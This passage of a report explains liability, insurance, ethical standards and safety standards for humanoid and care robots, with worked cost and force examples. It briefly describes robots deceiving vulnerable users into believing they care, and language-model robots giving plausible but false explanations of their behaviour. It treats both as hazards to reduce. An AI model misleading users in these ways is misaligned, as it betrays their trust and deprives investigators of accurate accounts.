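The directive hardly applies to the restaurant. If the robot was reasonably safe and the fault lay in the narrow aisles and hurried service, the diner has to rely on national law on negligence and premises liability.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help with claims of this kind. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. Whether the diner can get the restaurant's records therefore depends on national rules of procedure, which vary a good deal.

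The Product Liability Directive also needs national legislation to take effect, and EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to pass it. Germany's cabinet approved a draft law in December 2025. Delay would matter to injured people because a directive does not directly impose duties on private companies. If a country missed the deadline, its judges would have to interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as they could, but they could not rewrite the old law. The injured person might then have to sue the government for compensation that the directive would have provided and the old law did not.

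### The United States and Britain

The United States has no nationwide rule for injuries caused by AI. Courts apply state law, and for product claims they usually distinguish manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. A badly fitted brake is a manufacturing defect, for which liability is strict, meaning the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. In many states, a person claiming a design defect has to show that a reasonable safer design was available, which makes the claim similar to one for negligence. The diner would probably need an expert to testify that better training data or a longer stopping distance would have prevented her fall at an acceptable cost.

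In the United States, each side can demand documents from the other before trial and question the other's employees under oath. This helps claimants, and the EU directive only partly reproduces it. The process is expensive, though, and a lawyer working for a share of the winnings is unlikely to spend 50,000 dollars on experts for a minor injury such as a bruise.

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI was not the cause or that somebody else was also at fault. In September 2025, U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue the developers in federal court. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in early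 January 2027.

Recent lawsuits about robots have mostly concerned workplaces and cars. In 2025, a former Tesla technician sued the company and the robot maker FANUC for 51 million dollars, saying that a robot arm had knocked him unconscious in 2023. In November 2025, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, sued over his dismissal. He says he had warned executives that the robots could fracture a human skull, while the company says it dismissed him for poor performance. If a Figure robot injured someone, a lawyer would want to see those warnings.

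A court can divide responsibility for an injury between a machine's user and its manufacturer, as a Miami jury did in August 2025. The case involved a fatal 2019 crash in which a Tesla driver reached for his phone while using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. The jury assigned the driver 67% of the responsibility and Tesla 33%. It set the victims' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share roughly $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Such large awards give manufacturers a strong reason to take foreseeable human mistakes seriously, though few injuries at robot shows would lead to awards close to this size.

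Britain still relies on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the EU's old directive. The Act covers "goods or electricity", and lawyers disagree about whether that includes software supplied separately from a machine. There is less doubt about software built into a robot, because the robot is certainly goods. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began a review of product liability in 2025 and planned a public consultation for the second half of 2026. Until Parliament changes the law, claimants in Britain cannot rely on the EU's new presumptions.

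A five-year-old kicked by a humanoid robot has a fairly strong claim against whoever controls the premises if excited children were left to judge for themselves how far it could kick. In England and Wales, the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957 requires occupiers to be prepared for children to be less careful than adults.

### Why making one party pay can miss the best result

Compensation rules can also change how many accidents happen, because a company that has to pay for injuries has a financial reason to prevent them. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance each year of causing 100,000 in harm. The manufacturer could add a sensor for 150 a year, which would multiply the chance by 0.6. The operator could put up a barrier for 100 a year, which would multiply it by 0.5.

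| Precautions | Chance of harm | Expected harm per year | Cost of precautions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Sensor | 0.6% | 600 | 150 | 750 |
| Barrier | 0.5% | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| Both | 0.3% | 300 | 250 | 550 |

The total cost to society is lowest when the manufacturer fits the sensor and the operator puts up the barrier. But if only the manufacturer has to pay for accidents, the operator gains nothing by spending 100 on a barrier, so the manufacturer fits the sensor, the operator leaves out the barrier, and the total cost is 750. If only the operator has to pay, it puts up the barrier, the manufacturer leaves out the sensor, and the total cost is 600.

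Splitting the compensation equally does not help. With the barrier in place, the sensor prevents 200 of expected harm a year, so a manufacturer that pays for half the harm would spend 150 to save 100. No other fixed split works either, because the shares needed to make both precautions worthwhile add up to more than the whole. The manufacturer will add the sensor only if it pays for at least three quarters of the harm (150 out of 200). Once the robot has the sensor, the barrier prevents 300 of harm and costs 100, so the operator will add the barrier only if it pays for at least a third of the harm.

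A rule that depends on what each party did can get both to take precautions. Suppose the manufacturer pays for every accident unless the operator left out the barrier, in which case the operator pays for everything. The operator will spend 100 on the barrier to avoid a bill of at least 600. The manufacturer expects to pay 500 a year without the sensor, or 450 with it, including the sensor's cost, so it fits the sensor. The drawback is that a judge has to know that the barrier was worth having and find out whether it was there. Courts make this kind of judgement whenever they decide that someone was careless, but they make mistakes, and a minor injury such as a cut eyebrow rarely involves enough money to justify much research.

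Contracts can also correct a bad rule. If only the manufacturer is liable, it could offer the operator a discount of 200 a year for putting up the barrier. This would save the manufacturer 300 in expected compensation, so each party would gain 100. If only the operator is liable, it should be willing to pay up to 200 a year more for a robot with the sensor, which costs the manufacturer 150.

That second bargain leaves only 50 a year to share, and it could easily fail because the operator has to know how much the sensor reduces the danger, which the manufacturer has an incentive to exaggerate. In the first bargain, the manufacturer has to know that the barrier is still standing in the dining room. An insurer could help with both problems by charging less to insure a robot with the sensor and sending someone to check the barrier. But the bystander is not a party to these contracts, so while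 a manufacturer and an operator can sensibly agree who ends up paying, they must not be able to sign away the injured person's claim.

Calculations like this are only as reliable as their numbers. If the barrier cost 350 a year, perhaps because it took up the space of two tables, the sensor alone would be best. The totals also put a single price on an injury, although an injured child and an insurance company may value four teeth differently.

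### Manufacturer, operator, insurer or fund?

The main argument for making manufacturers pay is that they know the design and can improve thousands of robots with one update. They can also add the expected cost of injuries to the price, so that everyone who buys a robot contributes a little. The main argument for making operators pay is that they choose the place, the staff and the hours. *Who Is Liable When an Autonomous Robot Makes a Dangerous Decision?* (Singh, 2026) describes a European Parliament analysis that supports making operators pay, through compulsory insurance and strict liability that depends on the risk. The Parliament had already proposed something similar for high-risk AI in 2020, capping compensation for death or injury at two million euros.

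An injured person would probably do best if the manufacturer and the operator were both liable and she could collect from either. She would not have to work out whether the software or the aisle was at fault before being paid. The manufacturer and the operator could then argue over their shares, which they can afford to do better than she can. But a small restaurant might find it hard to bear strict liability for a robot whose inner workings it cannot inspect, and might reasonably go back to using waiters.

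Liability also does little good if the liable party can't pay. Suppose the operator in the example is a two-person rental business with assets of 10,000. It can lose at most 10,000, so a barrier that halves a 1% chance of injury saves it only 50 a year on average. It will not spend 100 on that, and an injured child with losses of 100,000 will go mostly uncompensated. Compulsory insurance would cover the child's losses. It would also give the business a reason to install the barrier if the insurer charges substantially more to businesses without one.

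A few governments require insurance for particular robots. Florida has required at least $100,000 of liability cover for pavement delivery robots since 2017, and South Korea has required operators of certified outdoor robots to carry insurance since 2023. *Робот ошибся — кто заплатит* (ПРАЙМ, 2026), published by the Russian business news agency Prime, describes several commercial policies in China. The insurer CPIC launched a policy for humanoids in September 2025 that covers damage to the robot and harm to third parties, and Ping An includes the price of insurance in lease payments. Such cover is not yet universal, even in China. Including insurance in the lease is a clever arrangement because many shows use rented robots and the smallest businesses are the least likely to buy a policy themselves.

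With so few past claims, insurers may set the wrong prices. If they overestimate the risk, careful operators pay too much. If they charge everyone the same, putting up a fence no longer lowers an operator's premium. Insurers should probably start with rough prices and correct them as claims come in, which would also provide some of the missing figures on how often robots hurt people.

British law on self-driving cars is a useful model. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a car that was driving itself pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. A similar rule for humanoid shows would have spared the family in Xiangyang most of their nine months of negotiation. The insurer would have had to argue with the museum, the contractor and Unitree instead, and it could have paid for experts.

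A no-fault fund pays injured people even if nobody is liable. New Zealand has compensated people this way for nearly all kinds of accidental injury since 1974, and in return they generally cannot sue for the same losses. A fund for robot injuries could pay when the robot's owner has disappeared, the manufacturer is bankrupt, or everyone took reasonable care. The EU directive allows countries to set up schemes, preferably without public money, for victims who cannot recover compensation because the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist.

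A fund that paid all compensation from an equal levy on each robot would give neither party in the example a reason to fit the sensor or the barrier, so both would leave them out and the yearly total would rise back to 1,000. The fund could avoid this by charging more for dangerous robots and reclaiming money from careless businesses, but it would then need many of the same investigations as a court. It would still pay the injured person sooner. A fund limited to robots would also give a child kicked by a humanoid a better claim than one kicked by a horse. That difference is hard to justify, which is a fairly good reason to prefer New Zealand's broader scheme.

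### Could the robot pay?

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a special legal status for robots "in the long run", under which the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The same resolution suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Electronic personality attracted by far the most attention, though it was the least developed of these ideas.

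A robot could be given a legal status similar to a company's without anyone having to believe that it is conscious. A company is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and lose lawsuits, although nobody thinks it has feelings. A similar status for robots could give the injured person a single defendant that is easy to find.

The problem with making a robot itself liable is that it earns nothing for itself, so its manufacturer or owner would have to provide the funds. If they gave it 10,000 and it caused harm worth 100,000, the injured person would lose 90,000 unless she could also sue them. Without that right, they would care about safety only up to the 10,000 they had put in, like the small rental business above. If she could still sue them, it is not clear what the robot's legal personality adds.

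More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected to the proposal in an open letter to the Commission in 2018. They argued that it overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do and would let manufacturers escape responsibility. They also worried that a legal status modelled on human beings would give robots human rights. This last objection is weaker, because lawmakers could give robots a few narrow powers, as they have done with companies. The objection about manufacturers is much harder to answer. The Parliament itself concluded in 2020 that AI systems did not need legal personality.

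The idea's remaining advantage is that the injured person would know where to send the bill. A registration number on the robot, linked to an insurance policy, would achieve this just as well, as it does for cars, and the policy could cover the whole 100,000.

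## What do ethical standards ask of those who make and run robots?

Ethical standards are guidance and rules for the people who design, sell and run robots, meant to prevent harm or at least make it easier to explain afterwards. As of December 2026, the main standards are voluntary, though China has begun work on a mandatory one for humanoid robots. The British standard BS 8611 covers how to look for ethical hazards in a robot, and IEEE 7001 covers how much people should be able to find out about what a robot did and why.

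### Principles and standards

Every standard rests on some value, even the ISO standards for toothbrushes, which reflect the idea that a product should not hurt its user. Winfield, in *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI* (2019), calls a standard explicitly ethical if it addresses a clearly stated ethical concern and helps people remove, reduce or at least notice the possible harm. A limit on how hard a robot's arm may press against someone is a safety rule with an unstated ethical purpose, whereas a procedure for checking whether a lonely user believes the robot loves her is explicitly ethical.

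Ethical principles state what people should value, such as honesty or privacy, while a standard gives engineers steps to follow or features to build, so an outsider may be able to check whether they complied. In December 2017, Winfield counted ten sets of principles for robots and AI, seven of them from that year. They had much in common, which suggests that agreeing on principles is easier than putting them into practice.

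Supporters of these standards see them as one part of "responsible robotics", which Winfield and colleagues define as designing, making, running, repairing and recycling robots in ways that most benefit society and least harm the environment. In practice, this means trying to anticipate a robot's effects, asking why anyone should build it, involving the people it will affect, and changing the design as a result. *Ethical Governance is essential to building Trust in Robotics and AI Systems* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2018) describes a roadmap that links ethics to standards and regulation.

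### The EPSRC principles

In September 2010, a group of British specialists in technology, industry, the arts, law and social science met to work out rules for robots. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder, put the result online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *Principles of Robotics*, later published it formally. They rejected Isaac Asimov's fictional laws because those laws instruct robots, whereas real rules have to instruct the people who design, sell and use them. In shortened form, their five principles are:

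1. Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with the law, including privacy law.
3. Robots are products, and their designers should make them safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured objects, and nobody should design them to deceive vulnerable users.
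5. It should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot.

The fifth principle is the most important for accountability. Boden and colleagues thought that robots should be treated like cars, which have a registered keeper in Britain, rather than like dogs and cats, whose owners did not have to register. They suggested a public register, perhaps only for robots that roam outside the home or work in places such as schools and hospitals. Alternatively, every robot could come with a searchable online licence that names its designer and the person who acquired it. They accepted that several people might share the liability, but the register would give an injured person a starting point for finding out who was liable.

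In Xiangyang, the family knew from the first day which museum to complain to, so a register of owners would have added little. A record of who had reprogrammed the robot would have been more useful. A register would help more when a delivery robot knocks someone down on a pavement and drives on, or when a rental firm takes its humanoid and leaves town.

China has started to build something similar. Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) reports that a development zone in the city opened a platform in June 2026 that can give each humanoid a unique identity from manufacture to recycling, and that robot "ID cards" are planned. If the record includes repairs and software changes as well as the owner's name, it could go further than the EPSRC group's proposal.

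Two philosophers have criticised how the principles mix different duties. Müller (2017), in *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, argues that the principles should separate existing legal duties from additional ethical ones. The second principle, for example, mostly requires people to obey existing law, while the fourth seems to go beyond it. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, suggests that the principles may need to distinguish the design of a robot from its use. The accidents at robot shows support her point, because a humanoid that kicks on command may be safe on an empty stage but dangerous when five-year-olds are standing around it.

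### BS 8611 and ethical risk assessment

The British Standards Institution turned these ideas into a method in BS 8611, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), which was almost certainly the first explicitly ethical standard for robots. The standard defines an ethical harm as anything likely to damage psychological, social or environmental well-being. An ethical hazard is a possible source of that harm, such as a robot that seems to have feelings. An ethical risk is the possible harm from exposure to the hazard, and assessors judge it by how often people are exposed and how badly it could affect them.

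The 2016 edition lists 20 hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal group includes deception, loss of trust, invasion of privacy, addiction and loss of jobs. For each hazard, a table gives the risk, ways to reduce it, and ways to check those measures. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), an account on the trade site MachineBuilding.net, gives the example of a robot that places "inappropriate trust" in a human. The risk is malicious or inadequate control, and the designer should make sure the robot can reach a safe state. For example, a robot dog has this problem if it obeys any child who picks up the controller.

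An assessment has three main steps. The team first lists the hazards and all the people and animals they might affect. It then judges how likely and how serious each harm is, in numbers or words. Finally, it decides how to reduce the risks until they are as low as reasonably practicable, and checks that the measures work. The team first tries to change the design, and adds safeguards if that is not practicable. Manuals and warning signs also matter, but BS 8611 recognises that some people near a robot cannot read or understand them.

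As a general rule, a robot should pose no greater ethical risk than a human doing the same thing. This test works well for a martial-arts show, where a human performer can stop if a child runs onto the stage. The robots in Linyi reportedly could not, so they would fail it. The test works less well for companionship, because a human carer may really care about the person, while a robot can only seem to.

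Robots that learn need extra attention because two that were identical when they left the factory may behave differently a year later. Designers and operators should be able to tell which ones have changed. The parents in Matthias's example would then at least have a way to find out that their robot dog had learned to gallop.

On 27 March 2023, BSI replaced the 2016 edition of BS 8611 with a new edition, which is still guidance. The revision updated the table of hazards, the ethical guidelines and the advice on verification to help people identify ethical risks better (BSI, 2023). In its project description, *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, BSI says it revised the standard because new types of robots had brought new hazards. It also warns that the suggested measures may not be enough in every situation.

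### Assessing a care robot

Suppose a company wants to sell a care robot to elderly people who live alone. The robot chats, reminds its user to take her medicine and calls for help if she falls. She also has an alarm pendant that works without the robot.

To find hazards, the company could use the method in *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024), which is adapted from safety engineering. A group takes each of the robot's functions and asks what would happen if that function differed from what the user expects. Seven guide words prompt the discussion: more, less, early, late, opposite, in addition and never. With "never", the group would quickly think of a fall that the robot does not report. With "more", they might think of a robot that asks how she feels so often that she takes it for a friend.

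The assessment of those two hazards might look like this:

| Hazard | Risk | Ways to reduce it | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | She stops wearing the pendant because she expects the robot to notice every fall | Show her a staged fall that the robot misses; have it remind her to wear the pendant | Measure how often users wear the pendant before and after they get the robot |
| Deception | She comes to believe that the robot cares about her | Remove phrases that suggest feelings; explain to her and her family how it works | Interview users after several weeks about what they think the robot feels |

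A useful robot can do harm if its user trusts it too much. Suppose a woman wears an alarm pendant during 80 of every 100 falls, and it always brings help when she wears it. The other 20 falls go unanswered. She then gets a robot that detects 70% of falls, whether or not she is wearing the pendant. If she wears the pendant as often as before, only 6 falls in 100 go unanswered. But if she trusts the robot so much that she wears the pendant during only 20 falls, the robot misses 30% of the other 80, so 24 go unanswered, four more than before she had the robot.

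The company can work out in advance what result would be unacceptable. If users wear the pendant during fewer than a third of their falls, the robot does more harm than good. A trial could use pendants that record when people wear them, though this monitoring would create its own privacy hazard and need the users' consent. If staged falls and reminders do not keep pendant use well above a third, the company should redesign the fall detector or leave it out.

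In *RoboTed*, Winfield and Winkle (2020) assessed an imaginary robot teddy bear that let parents watch and speak to their child from elsewhere. They rated the risk that parents would rely on this function too much as high, and suggested removing the function altogether. They rated deception as a medium risk, and proposed addressing it with a chatbot that never says things like "I like you" or "why are you sad?"

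For the care robot, the company could run thousands of test conversations and count the forbidden phrases. That would show whether the filter works, but not whether users still believe the robot cares. A robot that crosses the room to ask about a user's day may give that impression without mentioning feelings. Interviews test the belief directly, though a small trial can be falsely reassuring. If none of 20 users believes the robot cares, the share among all users could still plausibly be as high as 14%.

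Some deception may also be worth accepting. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats a machine that pretends to care as deceptive and therefore problematic, unless the benefit is large enough to outweigh this. If a robot's warm voice persuades more people to take their medicine, the company faces a conflict between honesty and health. Applying BS 8611 can reveal the conflict, but someone still has to decide whether the benefit justifies the deception.

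### IEEE 7001 and the accident investigator

IEEE 7001-2021, published in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022), sets transparency requirements that a robot either meets or does not. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the draft, which Winfield's working group wrote. The draft defines transparency as honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form the recipient can understand. It has separate scales, from 0 (no transparency) to 5, for users, the general public (including bystanders), safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

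The draft's levels for robots show how much the groups' needs differ:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records and replays the scene of an accident |
| 2 | An interactive visual guide or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands from users and outputs to the motors |
| 3 | An explanation, on request, of what the robot just did | A log in a standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
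| 4 | Answers to questions about what the robot would do in a given situation | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

For investigators, each level above the first includes the one before it. But for users, a designer can provide the visual guide without the manual. The general public gets less. At level 1, a robot must be hard to mistake for anything else and must identify itself as a machine.

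In Xiangyang, a level 2 log would have shown whether and when the controller pressed "kick", and what the motors did next. A level 4 log would be more useful for a robot that chose the movement itself. But a log helps a family only if they can get access to it.

A company is supposed to choose the levels with the help of an ethical risk assessment. Winfield, Booth and colleagues imagine a manufacturer of robot vacuum cleaners that wants to sell to hospitals and care homes. The manufacturer chooses level 3 for investigators. Recording the reasons for the robot's actions seems unnecessary because it has few behaviours and does not learn. The company has to justify leaving out the higher levels, and an investigator could later examine whether its justification was good.

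In 2021, most robots could not meet levels 3 and 4 for users. A robot that runs on a language model can now answer such questions fluently, but its answer may be plausible without giving the actual cause of its behaviour. Under the draft's definition, a false explanation does not count as transparency. Even true explanations can do harm. Winfield, Booth and colleagues cite research in which such explanations made people overconfident in a system, and they note that some explanations from a robot toy might reveal personal information about the child who owns it.

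### The rest of the 7000 series

IEEE 7001 belongs to a family of standards that grew out of an ethics initiative IEEE launched in 2016. By 2019, there were 14 working groups. IEEE 7000-2021 describes a process for dealing with ethical concerns while designing a system, and IEEE 7010-2020 covers effects on human well-being. Other projects have dealt with data privacy, biased algorithms, systems that nudge people's behaviour, and machines that fail safely. Most apply to software as well as robots, so a robot manufacturer has to work out what they mean for a physical machine.

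### China's rules of 2026

China is moving from general principles towards requirements for particular kinds of robots. On 28 February 2026, a technical committee released a plan for standards on humanoids and other AI with a physical body. Science and Technology Daily (2026) reports that one of the plan's six parts covers safety and ethics, and that 120 organisations worked on it. In August, the industry ministry proposed writing at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, including some on ethics and social impact (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026).

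Meanwhile, regulators were turning some ethical concerns into binding procedures. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, an analysis by 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) for the law firm Han Kun, describes trial measures on AI ethics reviews that took effect on 2 April. Rules for AI services that imitate people and interact with users emotionally followed on 15 July. Neither the measures nor the rules are specifically about robots, but a talking companion robot could raise the same concerns.

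On 30 November, China's science ministry issued ethics guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that, under the guidelines, robots should carry clear markings and must not hide that they are machines. People must be able to suspend, adjust or stop them. Developers of robots for children, elderly people and people with disabilities should prevent over-reliance and emotional manipulation. Chinese policy therefore now explicitly addresses both hazards in the care-robot example.

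Two days later, the industry ministry announced plans for a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoids. Under the proposed requirements described in Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026), a robot would have to keep reminding people that it is a robot and get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact. It would also need a single button that switches off its emotional mode and a unique code that nobody can alter. The standard would also cover how to trace responsibility. Public comment on the plan runs from 3 to 9 December 2026, so none of this is in force yet.

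Some of these requirements would be easy to check; for example, an inspector can press the button and see whether the emotional mode stops. The ban on encouraging emotional dependence is much harder to apply, because somebody must decide how much attachment is too much and how to measure it. A company could meet every requirement about buttons and reminders and still sell a robot that lonely people become emotionally dependent on.

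### Do the standards make robots safer?

So far, there is clearer evidence that people can use these methods than that the methods prevent harm. The teddy bear and the hospital vacuum cleaner are both fictional. Menon and colleagues tried their method on a real robot called Ari and recorded 21 ethical hazards, including some that recurred in different functions. All the participants liked the process, but they were the paper's five authors, and they did not have time to cover all the guide words and functions. They recognise that this may have biased the results.

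Evidence of adoption is not much better. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025) found that members of the public wanted well-being robots tested extensively on a diverse range of people. It describes commercial auditing services for AI without a body, but says that similar approaches for robots are still limited. China's August proposal sets a target for more than 200 companies to promote and apply its standards by 2028. That would measure adoption, but not whether the standards made anyone safer.

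Injuries are too rare to be a convenient way to test whether ethical assessment makes robots safer. Suppose that robots cause one injury per million hours without assessment and half as many with it. A study that followed each group for 10 million hours would expect 10 injuries among the unassessed robots and 5 among the assessed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Researchers could learn more quickly by counting near misses or measuring whether people keep wearing their pendants.

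The standards are also weakly tested. Winfield and Winkle acknowledge that risk assessment is subjective and that there are no agreed measures of over-trust. They found several hazards missing from the 2016 edition, including weak security and the lack of a data log. Menon and colleagues found two missing from the 2023 edition. One was that a user might start to doubt her own feelings because the robot keeps telling her she seems lonely. Defenders reply that the list is only a starting point, and that companies should repeat the assessment with users and psychologists as the product develops. This is reasonable, but the result then depends heavily on how thoroughly the company looks for hazards.

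The price of a standard is a smaller problem for manufacturers than for everyone else. BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023) costs about €236 before tax for 30 pages, which is trivial compared with the cost of developing a humanoid or the staff time for a proper assessment. But a parent who wants to know whether a museum followed good practice may not want to pay that much to read the standard. IEEE avoids this problem, at least for 7001, by including it in its free standards programme (IEEE, 2021).

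The main weakness of voluntary standards is that careless companies can ignore them. Winfield gives four ways they can gain force anyway: licensing authorities can require them, buyers can prefer companies that follow them, professional bodies can press their members to use them, and governments can write them into purchasing contracts. Consumer pressure seems weak for robot shows, since the child in the front row did not choose the robot. Purchasing contracts are more promising. Without waiting for a new law, a public museum could refuse to buy a humanoid that lacks a level 2 log and a written risk assessment.

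Companies can also use ethical standards just for show. Under the draft of IEEE 7001, a robot complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a user manual could be enough. Winfield, Booth and colleagues consider it misleading to call a robot "compliant" without giving its level for every group. BS 8611 avoids this problem because nobody may claim compliance with it, but outsiders then have no claim to check.

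Defenders regard such box-ticking as a misuse of the approach. *Responsible Robotics*, a blog post from the Bavarian research institute bidt, describes responsible innovation as a process in which developers keep adapting to what they learn. A company that only wants to look responsible can still ignore this. That would be harder if it had to publish its assessment before using the robot around the public. If the company had written that a fence was needed and there was none on the day of the accident, it would have to explain why.

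## Which safety rules apply to robots among the public?

Suppose a rental company brings a two-legged humanoid to a shopping mall for a martial-arts show, and an employee starts each routine with a controller while children watch. As of December 2026, China, the European Union and the United States have no binding safety rule written specifically for such a show. General laws still require the manufacturer not to sell an unreasonably dangerous machine and the mall to take reasonable care of its visitors. But the detailed requirements, such as limits on how hard a robot may hit someone, are in standards that are mostly voluntary, and several cover only factories.

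A voluntary standard can still have legal effects. A court may treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done, and a mall can require compliance with it in the rental contract. In the EU, if the authorities have officially cited a standard under a safety law, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

### ISO 13482 and its replacement

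The international standard most relevant to the mall robot is ISO 13482. The 2014 edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots*, covers three types in particular: mobile servants, physical assistants (which help a person to move) and person carriers. It addresses hazards through safe design, protective measures and information for users. A BSI consumer brochure lists some of these hazards, including falls, collisions, navigational errors and wrong decisions by the robot.

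A kick-boxing humanoid fits this edition badly because it does not serve, assist or carry anyone. The edition also excludes toys, and a cheap robot dog might count as one. But in later guidance, ISO considered how to apply the standard to all service robots, so a careful manufacturer of performing robots could already have used it.

The planned replacement removes most of this doubt. According to ISO, it covers service robots in personal and commercial use, but not industrial or medical applications. The 2024 draft also contained no requirements for robots in road traffic or robots that carry people. In June 2026 the replacement was a final draft awaiting approval, and it is unclear whether ISO has published it since. The testing company Intertek already advertises a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, but that does not confirm the standard's publication.

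Even after publication, the new edition may take years to affect many shows. The 2024 draft did not apply to robots built before its publication, and the 2014 edition has the same limit. A rental company could therefore keep using a humanoid built in 2025 that the new edition would never cover.

### The draft for robots that balance

ISO is also writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need power to stay upright and can fall when they lose it. According to Robot Today's trade analysis *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* (2026), a robot that falls this way can hit someone, drop its load, or damage its battery and start a fire. Experts from the robot makers Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics help lead work on the standard.

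ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which has reached the committee-draft stage, applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It would not cover the mall or the shows in Chengdu, Linyi and Urumqi. For robots elsewhere, the draft refers readers to other standards, such as ISO 13482.

The ISO standard also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under a person's control. This exclusion is odd in a standard about balance. If an employee steers a humanoid with joysticks while software keeps it upright, a power failure makes it fall just as it would if it were navigating autonomously. The exclusion could leave out many performing robots even if ISO extended the standard to public places.

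Shows could still benefit indirectly because manufacturers may sell the same model to factories and rental companies. A robot that falls more safely in a warehouse would probably also fall more safely in a mall.

Another new ISO standard for legged robots covers performance rather than safety. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV reported in September 2026 that it sets tests for movement on stairs, on slopes and around obstacles, and also takes account of perception and decisions. A buyer could use the results to compare how well two robots walk, but not how hard their legs could hit someone.

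### How hard may a robot touch someone?

The best-known contact limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with staff. ISO has since merged it into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots, as The Robot Report explains. The 2016 specification limits the force and pressure on each part of the body. A robot that traps someone's abdomen may push with at most 110 newtons, roughly the weight of 11 kilograms, and with at most 140 newtons on any square centimetre. A brief blow may reach twice those values.

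Both limits are necessary. A push of 110 newtons through a flat pad of 10 square centimetres produces a pressure of 11 newtons per square centimetre. The same push through a screw head of half a square centimetre produces 220, which is well over the pressure limit.

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats the body as a spring. The peak force is

F = v × √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m₁ + 1/m₂.

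Here v is the impact speed, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m₁ and m₂ are the moving masses of the robot and the person. For an adult's abdomen, the specification uses a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kilograms. The table applies the formula to three invented impacts, one with a humanoid of the average weight that Prather and Keller found.

| Impact with an adult's abdomen | Moving mass of robot | Speed | Peak force | Limit for a brief blow |
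|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow swing of a foot | 5 kg | 1 m/s | 211 N | 220 N |
| Fast kick | 5 kg | 4 m/s | 843 N | 220 N |
| Whole robot walking into someone | 66 kg | 0.5 m/s | 250 N | 220 N |

The last figure is probably a little high because the calculation treats the robot as one rigid block. But the fast kick is nearly four times over the limit, and no plausible amount of padding would make it acceptable. A robot has to perform such kicks out of the audience's reach.

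The limits may not protect children. The pressure limits rest largely on experiments at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed on different parts of the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. Pain usually starts well before injury, so adults have some margin, but it is much less certain how much of that margin remains for a four-year-old. When ISO published the personal-care standard in 2014, it warned that there were no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits for collisions.

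Height makes a bigger difference, because a kick that would land on an adult's thigh can hit a small child in the face. The specification limits trapping force to 220 newtons at the thigh and 65 at the face. It makes no allowance for a brief blow to the face, and calls for designers to prevent contact there wherever reasonably practicable.

If the slow foot in the first row hit a child with a moving mass of 10 kilograms, and the stiffness were the same, the peak force would drop from 211 to 183 newtons because the child's lighter body would be pushed back more easily. But the child would also be more likely to fall backwards and might hit their head on a hard floor.

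### European law

The EU regulates social robots as machines. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 is due to replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to assess risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and to reduce them through design where possible. They must then document the result, declare that the machine complies and attach the CE mark. When people share a space with a machine, its design must also account for possible contact and psychological stress.

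Manufacturers can check most machines themselves, but an independent body must do so if software with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning performs a safety function. A humanoid that keeps learning to recognise people and uses that ability to decide when to stop would need this independent check, while one that only repeats a fixed dance would not. It is less clear whether a person detector counts as self-evolving if it finished learning before the sale, which is probably the more common design.

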